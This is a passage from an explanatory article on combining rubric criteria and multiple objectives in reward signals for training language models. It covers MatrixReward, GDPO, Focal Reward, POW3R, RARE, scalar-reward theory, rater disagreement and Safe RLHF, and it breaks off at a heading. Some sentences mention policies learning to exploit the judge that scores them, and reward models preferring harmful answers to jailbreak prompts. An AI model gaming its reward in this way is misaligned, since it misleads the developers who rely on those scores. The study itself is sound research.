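| Rubric, overall score and code | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The overall score was better than the rubric at ranking responses but worse for training a writing model. Together they ranked responses much better than either did alone, which suggests that their errors differ. The combination also depended less on rubric quality. When an open model wrote the rubrics instead of GPT-5, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 2.0 points with the rubric alone and by 0.6 points with all three signals.

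Code helped most where one would expect. It added 3.5 points on IFEval, which uses programs to check similar constraints, and 0.9 on WritingBench.

The formula still allows cancellation, now between the signals. Suppose the man also asks for an answer of at most 50 words, and only C is too long. With invented overall scores of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.8 for C, and α = 1, the rewards are:

- A: (0.5 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.70
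- B: (0.5 + 1 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.60
- C: (0.8 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.53

The best medical answer now ranks last, below one that has no warning. A single length check counts as much as the whole rubric, and its share of the reward grows as α falls. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed formula doesn't resolve severe disagreement between the signals.

### Comparing responses on each criterion

Shen, Liu and colleagues address cancellation more directly in *MatrixReward* (October 2026). They argue that existing rubric rewards have two problems. A judge that scores one response at a time has no stable standard when there is no reference answer, and a weighted average can hide large differences between responses.

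First, a judge compares every pair of responses on every criterion. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a response's win rate on a criterion is its average over all its opponents. On the bleeding warning, A beats B and ties with C, so its win rate is 0.75.

| Criterion | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Offers a safer alternative | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
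| Is clear and brief | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Second, the method gives a criterion more weight if it separates the responses strongly, and less if it ranks them much as other criteria do. It then combines these calculated weights with the original ones. For the warfarin group, the weights barely change, from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.49, 0.29 and 0.22.

Third, the method builds an imaginary best response from the highest weighted win rate on each criterion and an imaginary worst response from the lowest. The reward depends on the distance to each:

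reward = distance to worst / (distance to worst + distance to best)

These are straight-line distances, so the method squares the shortfalls before adding them. The original weights give a rough illustration. A misses criteria worth 3 and 2, so its distance from the best response is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. B misses one criterion worth 5, so its distance is 5. A weighted sum would deduct 5 from both, but this method penalizes B's one large failure more than A's two smaller ones.

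The full calculation gives rewards of 0.57 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.72 for C, and advantages of about −0.01, −1.22 and 1.23. B is now clearly the worst, and the update hardly affects A.

This protection depends on how the rubric divides the requirements. Suppose the warning were split into two criteria worth 2.5 each, one for mentioning bleeding and one for saying the combination is risky. If A and C met both and B met neither, B's large failure would become two medium ones. The full calculation would then score B above A, 0.52 to 0.48. A rule that requires the warning would not have this problem.

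### What the comparisons and distances contribute

Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts from UltraFeedback, with three to five criteria per prompt and eight responses per group. They measured the average score on four chat and writing benchmarks, and changed parts of the method to see which mattered.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full MatrixReward | 63.0 |
| Same, but one request covers all criteria for a pair | 62.2 |
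| Original rubric weights only | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum of win rates instead of distances | 59.8 |
| Separate scores instead of comparisons | 57.9 |
| Comparisons of whole responses, using the win rate | 61.8 |
| One overall score for each response, with ordinary GRPO | 54.8 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing responses. A simple win rate from comparisons of whole responses came within 1.2 points of the full method and beat the weighted sum of win rates for each criterion. Splitting the comparisons by criterion therefore helped only with a better aggregation rule than a weighted sum.

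The same model judged the responses in training and in all four benchmarks, which could favour policies that had learned to score well with that particular judge. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so the gap of 1.2 points is weak evidence. The gap is in the same direction for Qwen2.5-7B, with 49.8 for MatrixReward and 48.0 for comparisons of whole responses.

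The full method also requires much more computation. It sends the judge 112 requests for a typical group, compared with eight when the judge scores each response once. Over the whole run, it used 2.00 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 0.07 billion. Covering all the criteria for a pair in one request reduced this to 0.52 billion and lowered the average score by only 0.8 points, which looks like a better tradeoff.

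### Normalising each criterion separately

GRPO normally adds the criterion scores first and then compares the totals within the group. GDPO, a method that Liu, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2026, reverses the order. It normalises each criterion within the group and then combines the results:

combined advantage = sum over criteria of w × (s − group mean of s) / group standard deviation of s

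GDPO keeps some information that ordinary GRPO loses. For example, suppose a group has two responses, scored on two criteria that each have a weight of 1. The better response could win on one criterion and tie on the other, or it could win on both. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases, because it rescales the total. GDPO gives +1 and −1 in the first case and +2 and −2 in the second, so a more decisive win has a larger effect.

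Criterion scores can still cancel out under GDPO. In the warfarin group, one response differs from the other two on every criterion, so all three criteria have the same standard deviation. A and B still tie at −0.21 each, with C at 0.42. GDPO changes the relative influence of the criteria only when some divide the group more evenly than others. If one response in eight omits the warning, the standard deviation for that criterion is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a criterion that half the responses meet. GDPO divides by the standard deviation, so the rare omission has more influence.

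In tests by Shen, Liu and colleagues, GDPO scored 55.6 with Qwen3-8B, against 54.8 for ordinary GRPO, and the two methods tied at 38.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. The judge gave separate scores for GDPO but one overall score for GRPO, so the 0.8-point difference may not come from the normalisation. The researchers had also adapted GDPO to criteria that change from prompt to prompt.

### Criteria that every response meets

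As a policy improves, it may saturate some criteria, meaning that it meets them every time. If all the responses to the man on warfarin warn of bleeding, each gets the same five points, and GRPO removes them when it subtracts the group's mean. The criterion then has no effect on the update, whatever its weight.

Researchers have tried to deal with saturated criteria by shifting weight towards criteria that still have room for improvement or still separate the responses. They have also tried replacing saturated criteria with new ones. Only replacement can help when every criterion is fully saturated, because the responses then have identical marks on each criterion and no choice of weights can separate them.

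### Reweighting: Focal Reward and POW3R

Huang and colleagues developed Focal Reward because they found that fixed weights could reward polish while a policy still failed on harder requirements. The method first estimates how saturated each criterion is, as the average score in the group divided by the maximum. Responses with higher rewards count for more in this average. It then changes the weights:

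new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − saturation)²

A small constant keeps the weights above zero, and a final step restores their original total. The method repeats this for each group, using scores the judge has already given, so it adds almost no computation.

Across the three Qwen models, the better version of Focal Reward beat the better fixed weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. Huang and colleagues say that it beat the strongest fixed rule in all 18 model-benchmark comparisons, which is true if one picks the better of its two versions each time. With Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard, the version that starts from equal weights scored 59.8, slightly below the 60.1 for equal weights left unchanged. The policies improved most clearly on criteria that the original model had met poorly.

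In the warfarin group, however, the formula gives the highest reward to the only response that doesn't warn of bleeding. Two of the three responses warn of bleeding, two offer an alternative and one is clear. If all the responses count equally when estimating saturation, the weights change from 5, 3 and 2 to about 3.1, 1.9 and 5.0, and the rewards become 0.31 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.50 for C. B wins because it is the only clear response and clarity now has the most weight. A group of three with yes-or-no marks exaggerates the effect, and the weights would change again once more responses were clear. But the formula can still give a less important criterion more weight because it has more room for improvement.

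POW3R, which Tyagi, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2026, instead gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. It adjusts the weights using the variance of each criterion's yes-or-no marks, which is highest when half the responses meet the criterion. In the warfarin group, all three criteria have the same variance, so the adjustment doesn't favour any of them.

POW3R did worse than the original weights in later tests. Yang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on POW3R, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had a stronger reference judge evaluate it on HealthBench's hard questions. Late in training, POW3R averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the original weights, and it was behind at every checkpoint they compared. The best scores were almost equal, at 31.0% and 31.2%, so POW3R's disadvantage came from a steeper decline later on. Yang and colleagues suggest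 that POW3R puts more pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. They used its default settings and tested it only on questions unlike the training data.

Shen, Liu and colleagues also found that POW3R scored 53.0, below ordinary GRPO's 54.8, while another reweighting method, SAW, scored 57.4. SAW divides a criterion's spread by its average score, so like Focal Reward it gives more weight to criteria that responses meet poorly. This may work better than weighting by disagreement alone, but nobody has tested Focal Reward and POW3R under the same conditions.

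The choice matters most for rare failures. Suppose seven of eight responses warn of bleeding, and four are clear. The table shows the penalty for a missing warning relative to the penalty for a lack of clarity. The third row uses a simple rule that multiplies each weight by the variance, which is the idea behind POW3R but not its full formula. The last row again counts all responses equally.

| Rule | Influence of the warning | Influence of clarity | Ratio |
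|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Normalising each criterion, as in GDPO | 15.1 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Multiplying by variance | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Focal Reward | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Under the Focal Reward formula, the one response that omits the warning loses less than a sixth as much as an unclear response does. This may be harmless when the criterion that nearly all responses meet is grammar, but it is worrying when that criterion prevents injury. A developer could exclude such criteria from the reweighting and make them requirements.

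### Replacement: RARE

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) replaces a criterion only when all the responses in a group receive full marks on it. A language model looks at the same responses and writes up to three new criteria for differences that the remaining rubric misses. The judge scores the responses on the new criteria before the policy is updated. The other criteria and their scores don't change, and each new criterion has the same maximum score as the old one.

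They tested the method on video scripts. In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained every element the user had asked for. The new criterion was whether the story's events made causal sense. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another got zero because it called the ghost a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,393 requests and tested it on 596 others. GPT-5.4 scored the scripts on twelve fixed measures, and the table gives averages over four training runs.

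| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric shared by all prompts of one video type | 72.8 |
| RARE, new criteria describe merits | 74.0 |
| RARE, new criteria describe merits or faults | 74.6 |
| RARE, new criteria describe faults | 75.8 |

Criteria about faults worked best, perhaps because pointing to a flaw in a script is easier than describing what an excellent script would contain. When the researchers rescored the responses, 78.2% of the replacement criteria produced differing scores where the original criteria had not. About a quarter of the new criteria they tracked into the second pass through the data had become saturated again.

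Changing the criteria was not enough by itself. Tian and colleagues also adapted the method from *DR Tulu*, which adds new criteria and keeps those whose scores vary most. This version scored 70.4, below both fixed rubrics. Like the POW3R results, this suggests that how much scores vary between responses is a poor guide to what a reward should measure.

GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also judged the final scripts, so the scores could partly reflect its own preferences. The researchers therefore asked five computer science students to compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. A majority preferred RARE in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine. This supports the result, although the sample is small and the students were not professional writers. On WritingBench, the improvement over a fixed rubric was much smaller, from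 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

Unlike reweighting, replacing a criterion removes it from the reward, so the policy may stop meeting it. If every response in a group warns the man about bleeding, RARE might replace the warning with a criterion about explaining which symptoms need urgent care. A later response could then omit the warning without losing points. Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still largely met the earlier requirements, but each policy went through its training data only twice.

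Full marks across one group are also weak evidence that a policy has mastered a requirement. If the policy omits the warning in 5% of its responses, all eight responses in a group will still include the warning about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The criterion could then be replaced, even though one patient in 20 would receive no warning.

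## What a single number can and cannot represent

Critics of scalar rewards often list several failures together. For example, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, write that a weighted sum cannot reach some of the best tradeoffs between objectives, that it lets a high score for usefulness offset a severe violation, and that averaging people's preferences erases minority views. These three claims rest on different mathematics, and each holds only under certain conditions.

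### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose the policy writes three replies to the parent whose baby has a fever, and a judge scores each from 0 to 1 for completeness and for clarity. Reply A contains everything a doctor would want but is unreadable, and scores (1, 0). Reply B is very clear but contains almost no information, and scores (0, 1). Reply C is partly complete and partly clear, and scores (0.45, 0.45).

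No reply beats another on both criteria. All three are therefore on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve on one criterion without a loss on another. A weighted sum still never picks C:

| Weight on completeness | Weight on clarity | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

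When two weights add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so either A or B always scores at least 0.5. On a graph of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B, where the frontier bends inwards. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours solutions in such regions. With equal weights, the GRPO advantages are 0.71 for A, 0.71 for B and −1.41 for C, so training makes C, the compromise, less likely.

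But a policy can vary its reply. If it writes A half the time and B half the time, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both criteria. Mixing in this way fills in any inward bend of the frontier. Bao and colleagues' claim that a weighted sum cannot recover policies in such regions is therefore too strong if the scores are averages and a developer can mix policies at random.

A weighted sum doesn't favour the mixture either. With equal weights, a policy that always writes A, one that always writes B and every mixture of the two all have an expected reward of 0.5.

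Whether a mixture is acceptable depends on the task. If someone asks for twenty birthday messages, ten funny ones and ten sincere ones might be ideal. But a mixture would give half the parents a reply they can't understand and the other half a reply that tells them nothing, although the averages look balanced.

When every reply has to be balanced, using the lowest score on any criterion as the reward can select C. A and B then get 0 and C gets 0.45, so their advantages become −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. This reward is still a single number, so the objection applies to weighted sums when each response must be a compromise, not to scalar rewards in general. The minimum also has drawbacks, and it did worse than weighted sums in the training runs by Huang and colleagues.

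### Strict priorities

A developer may want one criterion to take priority over all the others combined. This is called a lexicographic order because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. In the warfarin example, the bleeding warning might come first, a safer alternative second and clarity third.

A weighted sum can exactly represent a strict priority order among yes-or-no criteria if each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined. If warning of bleeding has a weight of 4, offering an alternative 2, and clarity 1, a response that only warns of bleeding scores 4, while one that offers an alternative and is clear but has no warning scores 3. Ten criteria would need weights from 512 down to 1. The method also works for finer scores with a finite number of levels. For three criteria scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights of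 121, 11 and 1 are enough, because one point on the top criterion adds 121 and the other two criteria can add at most 120.

A single reward can't represent a strict priority of one criterion over another if the scores can be any number in a range, a result usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose safety comes first and clarity second, both scored from 0 to 1. At each level of safety, perfect clarity must earn a higher reward than no clarity, so each level takes up an interval on the number line. These intervals can't overlap, because any gain in safety must outweigh any gain in clarity. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But safety can take any real value from 0 to 1, and there are more of those values than there are fractions, so no such reward exists. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes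 the same fact geometrically, saying that no mapping from a square to a line preserves this order, although the two contain equally many points.

The impossibility matters little in practice for scoring individual responses, because a judge's scores have a limited number of digits and suitable weights therefore exist. A strict order over fine scores would also be undesirable. A reply with a safety score of 0.701 would beat one with 0.700 however unclear the first reply was, and the judge's errors are probably much larger than that difference.

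Developers who say that safety comes first may really mean that a response has to be safe enough before anything else counts. A scalar reward can express this too:

reward = safety if safety is below 0.9, otherwise 1 + clarity

### Priorities over a policy's average behaviour

The weights 4, 2 and 1 put individual responses in the right order, but training changes how often a policy writes each kind of response. Suppose policy X always warns of bleeding but never offers an alternative and is never clear, so its average reward is 4. Policy Y leaves out the warning in 1% of its responses but always offers an alternative and is always clear, so its average is 0.99 × 4 + 2 + 1 = 6.96. Y gets the higher reward even though a strict priority on the warning would rank X first.

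Raising the weight of the warning to 1,000 reverses the result, with X scoring 1,000 and Y scoring 993. But a third policy that omits the warning in only 0.1% of its responses would still beat X, with a score of 1,002. For any finite weight on the warning, the other criteria can outweigh the omissions if they are rare enough.

Shakerinava and colleagues trace this to an assumption called continuity. It means that, given a good outcome, a mediocre one and a terrible one, some gamble between the good and the terrible outcomes is exactly as attractive as the mediocre one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if preferences between gambles satisfy continuity and three other conditions, they amount to maximising the average of a single number. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that dropping continuity and keeping the other three leads to a list of numbers compared in strict order. Shakerinava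 and colleagues add a condition they call Safety First, under which any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative, and they need two numbers to represent such preferences.

It isn't clear that anyone should want safety to take absolute priority in a language model. A policy typically gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so two policies will rarely have exactly the same chance of a dangerous answer, and clarity and helpfulness would almost never count. A finite weight at least sets an explicit exchange rate, which people can criticize as too high. With weights of 1,000, 2 and 1, the developer accepts up to 0.3 percentage points more missing warnings in return for full marks on the other two criteria.

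### "Reward is enough" and the reply

The broader dispute about scalar rewards concerns AI agents in general. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. As background, the paper states that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" as well as risk-averse preferences.

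Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss some compromises and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. They also argue that an agent can adjust almost immediately when its goals change if it has learned about each objective separately, but has no basis for adapting if it receives only a total score.

Vamplew and colleagues' objections are stronger against Silver and colleagues' remark about weighted combinations of objectives than against their main hypothesis. That hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing some reward, and Silver and colleagues distinguish it from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can represent all goals. An agent could become highly capable by maximising a reward that represents its designers' goals badly. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation,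 and argue separately that maximising one is dangerous.

The argument about changing goals applies to rubrics because a developer who keeps the score for each criterion can change the weights later, even if training uses only the total.

### What Skalse and Abate proved

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a limit on what a scalar reward can represent. The paper considers rules that rank policies by their average scores on several objectives. A single reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the averages.

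It follows that, apart from a few degenerate cases, no scalar reward can reproduce any of these rules:

- Rank policies by the first objective and use the second only to break ties.
- Rank policies by their lowest average on any objective.
- Count how many objectives reach a set threshold.
- Maximise one objective among policies that reach a threshold on another.

The three replies to the parent show why a single reward can't represent a rule that ranks by the lowest average. Always writing A gives averages of (1, 0) and always writing B gives (0, 1), so the lowest is 0 in both cases. Mixing them equally raises the lowest average to 0.5, so the rule ranks the mixture above both. But the mixture's expected reward is halfway between those of A and B, so it can't be higher than both.

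The theorem allows the lowest score on each response to be the reward. That reward gives the mixture an average of 0, because every response in it scores 0 on one criterion. Any formula can combine a response's scores before averaging over responses, but a rule applied to the averages has to be a weighted sum.

One of the theorem's two other important conditions is that the reward must be Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. This would seriously restrict a robot whose best action depends on how much reward it has already received, but it matters much less for text because the state can include the prompt and everything written so far. A judge can therefore score the finished response by any formula.

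Skalse and Abate prove that Markovian rewards cannot in general express the usual forms of risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or 0. They note an exception for problems shaped like a tree, where each sequence of actions ends in a different place, and text generation has this shape. A developer can replace each response's score with its square root, so that the certain option scores higher (2.24) than the gamble does on average (1.66). Silver and colleagues were therefore right about risk-averse preferences in this setting.

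The other condition is that the reward must rank every pair of policies correctly, not just identify the best one. If only the best policy mattered, the problem would be almost trivial, because a reward of 1 for reply C and 0 for everything else makes "always write C" the best policy. Skalse and Abate chose the stricter condition because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly. That reasoning fits language models well, though a developer may not need every comparison to be right.

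### Raters who disagree

A reward model trained on comparisons has to combine people as well as criteria. Suppose three raters rank responses a, b and c as follows:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Two of the three raters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

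No set of scores can match these votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. Response a would have to score 0.69 above b, b 0.69 above c, and c 0.69 above a, but these three differences must sum to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss per comparison is 0.693 nats (the unit of the loss when it uses natural logarithms), about 0.057 more than the 0.637 for a model that predicted the true two-thirds.

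Equal scores are reasonable for the group, since each response is one rater's favourite and another's last choice. But three responses that everyone found equally good would also get equal scores. A developer couldn't tell from the scores whether people were indifferent or disagreed strongly, and giving different people different responses would help only if they disagreed.

Majority preferences don't form a cycle if raters differ only in how long they want a reply to be and each prefers replies closer to their own ideal length. Cycles need disagreement along more than one dimension, which is likely for open-ended text.

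### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on information missing from its training data. They call this information hidden context. It can be the rater's identity, their mood, or the criterion they were told to use.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Each of them would lose 1 point of value from the information, while each of the other users would gain 10. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But in 80% of comparisons users would prefer the response without it, so the Bradley-Terry model scores the response with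 it 1.39 lower.

More comparisons wouldn't help. If the low-income students gained only 0.1 points each, the average effect would be −0.78, but the votes would still split 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons. Ratings can recover it, because a model trained to minimise squared error learns the average rating. This works only if a point represents the same value for every rater, but people use rating scales differently.

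They also find that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to learn any scores. The Borda count, which corresponds to an old voting rule, is the average probability that a response beats the others.

The Borda count can disagree with the majority. If 60% of raters rank three responses a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a, the Borda count puts b first, even though most raters prefer a.

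| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| a | 60% against b, 60% against c | 0.6 |
| b | 40% against a, 100% against c | 0.7 |
| c | 40% against a, 0% against b | 0.2 |

A majority prefers a to each of the others, but b gets the highest score. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures puts b about 0.3 above a, so the model predicts that 42% of raters prefer a to b, when 60% do. If c had not been in the data, a would have scored higher than b. A reward model's ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer collected.

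It also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the 60% pretended to prefer c to b, b's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and a would win.

The criterion a rater uses to compare responses can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's public comparisons, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and developers often pool the two sets of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. They also trained models that output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number, and judged responses by the bottom of that range.

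| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the comparisons produced a model that often accepted a harmful answer because it was helpful. Using the bottom of the range cut this by more than half without reducing accuracy, presumably because a response that is helpful but harmful has a wide range. The model trained on harmlessness alone was much safer still, but no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers tested 2023 reward models on fixed pairs and didn't train a policy against the models. They knew which criterion each rater had used, so they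 could also have trained a separate model for each criterion. Their method is more useful when nobody has recorded that information.

### Richer representations and consistent rankings

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more detailed internal representation lets a reward model distinguish more responses, but can also expose preference cycles that no score can fit.

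The loss above the best possible prediction is exactly the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the representation doesn't distinguish. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the representation preserves but that don't fit any single ranking.

They illustrate this with a cycle like the one above, among three responses whose two yes-or-no features are (1, 0) for a, (0, 1) for b and (1, 1) for c. A score based only on the first feature must be the same for a and c, so it predicts a 50% preference for each, although two-thirds of raters prefer c. Adding the second feature distinguishes all three responses, but no single score can reproduce the cycle of preferences among them.

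The total loss in this example is 0.057 nats with either one feature or both. With one feature, all of it is embedding loss, because the preferences average out to 50% for every pair that the model can distinguish. With both features, all of it is agreement cost. The best scores are equal in either case.

A representation that keeps all the old information and adds more still allows every scoring rule that was possible before, so its best possible fit to the same preferences can't be worse. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on how often cycles appear rises as the representation becomes richer, which is weaker than proving that the total loss rises. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, they often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate representation size. If their richer representations kept all the earlier information, the increase in loss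 beyond that size probably came from something besides the cycles, such as imperfect fitting.

A better representation can reveal that people disagree, but adding more detail after that won't make a single score fit them all.

### Cycles between criteria

The same cycle can arise without any disagreement between people. Replace the three raters with accuracy, clarity and brevity, and suppose a judge gives these invented scores:

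| Criterion | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **1.6** | **1.8** | **1.2** |

Response a beats b on accuracy and brevity, b beats c on accuracy and clarity, and c beats a on clarity and brevity. Comparing the responses in pairs and picking whichever wins on more criteria would therefore produce a cycle, with no overall winner. Total scores can't form a cycle because they are ordinary numbers, and here b has the highest total.

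The weighted sum avoids the cycle by assuming that the scales are comparable. Here, a tenth of a point of accuracy must count as much as a tenth of a point of brevity. Suppose the judge used a wider range for brevity and gave 0.6, 0.1 and 1.0. The order on each criterion would be the same, but the totals would become 1.7, 1.5 and 1.6, and b would drop from first to last.

Adding a constant to every brevity score would not change how responses rank, but stretching the scale can. Economists face the same problem when they add up the wellbeing of different people. A theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Skalse and Abate present as the counterpart of their own, shows that under certain conditions a group's preferences must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory leaves the scale of each person's utility arbitrary, so someone still has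 to decide how to weigh a point of one person's utility against a point of another's.

Rubrics with yes-or-no marks make this assumption easier to see. With such marks, counting the criteria on which each of two responses wins gives the same result as comparing how many criteria each one meets, so no cycle can arise. The weights set the exchange rate between criteria. If the bleeding warning has a weight of 5 and clarity has a weight of 2, the warning is worth two and a half times as much, and a doctor can dispute that ratio.

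Another way around the problem is to rank the responses on each criterion and ignore the size of the differences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count does this by replacing each value with the share of alternatives below it, then averaging those shares. Responses a, b and c each come first once, second once and last once, so they tie. The win rates in MatrixReward work similarly within a group. Stretching a scale no longer affects the scores, but a response's score now depends on which responses it was compared with, and a small lead counts as much as a large one.

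A developer could also let the judge decline to choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four answers to a comparison: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. An expert answers "incomparable" when each option is better on some objective. Drago and colleagues treat these pairs, which are usually discarded, as evidence of where objectives conflict, and use them to learn a separate score for each objective.

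Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes training harder. That answer should be likely when the first option is much better on accuracy and much worse on clarity, or the reverse. Halfway between these cases the options are equal, and "equivalent" should be the most likely answer. The loss for "incomparable" is therefore low at both ends and higher in the middle. Drago and colleagues prove that any model with the behaviour they require has a loss with more than one valley, so training may settle in the wrong one.

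As the number of criteria grows, one response is less likely to beat another on all of them. With two unrelated criteria and no ties, one of two random responses wins on both half the time. With seven, about as many as in the average rubric that Gunjal and colleagues used, one response wins on all of them only 1.6% of the time. Criteria in real rubrics often overlap, which would raise this figure, but many comparisons would still have no response that wins on every criterion, and training would need another rule to decide which response to encourage.

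## Training methods that keep the objectives separate

A developer can train a model without first deciding how much of one criterion to trade for another. One option is to replace a weight with a limit, such as a maximum level of harm. Another is to train a policy that accepts different weights when someone uses it.

### A limit on harm instead of a weight

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by setting a limit on harmfulness. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The cost model gives more harmful responses higher scores.

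Comparisons alone would not be enough for the cost model. Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, so a limit of zero would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term for each response's safety label:

extra loss = −log sigmoid(s × cost), where s is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one

A harmful response adds 1.31 to the loss if its cost is −1, but only 0.13 if its cost is 2. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

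The crowdworkers also agreed with one another more often when asked about the two qualities separately. Their agreement rate was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

Ideally, no response would ever cost more than zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so the researchers limited the average:

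maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

### One step of the update

The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem that ordinary training can handle. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective with an explicit limit:

L = average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier λ is the current price of harm. Training alternates between changing the policy to raise L and changing λ, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also handle images, gives the rule for λ:

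ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + learning rate × old λ × (average cost − limit)

Suppose λ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, the limit is 0 and the policy's average cost is 2. Then ln(new λ) = 0 + 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, so λ rises to 1.22.

This small change can reverse the policy's next update. Take the two replies to the parent whose baby has a fever, and suppose that the warm, dangerous reply B has the higher reward and also the higher cost. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the combined training loss by 1 + λ, which amounts to using this advantage:

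combined advantage = (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward advantage | −1 | +1 |
| Cost advantage | −1 | +1 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined, λ = 1.22 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Training now makes B less likely. If the average cost later drops to −2, the next step lowers λ to 0.96, and helpfulness narrowly outweighs harm again.

The policy still learns from a weighted sum at each step, but training finds the weight that meets a limit the developer has chosen. Skalse and Abate proved that no fixed reward can rank policies by one objective subject to a threshold on another. Their theorem doesn't rule out this method, because the reward changes as the policy does.

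### How well the limit worked

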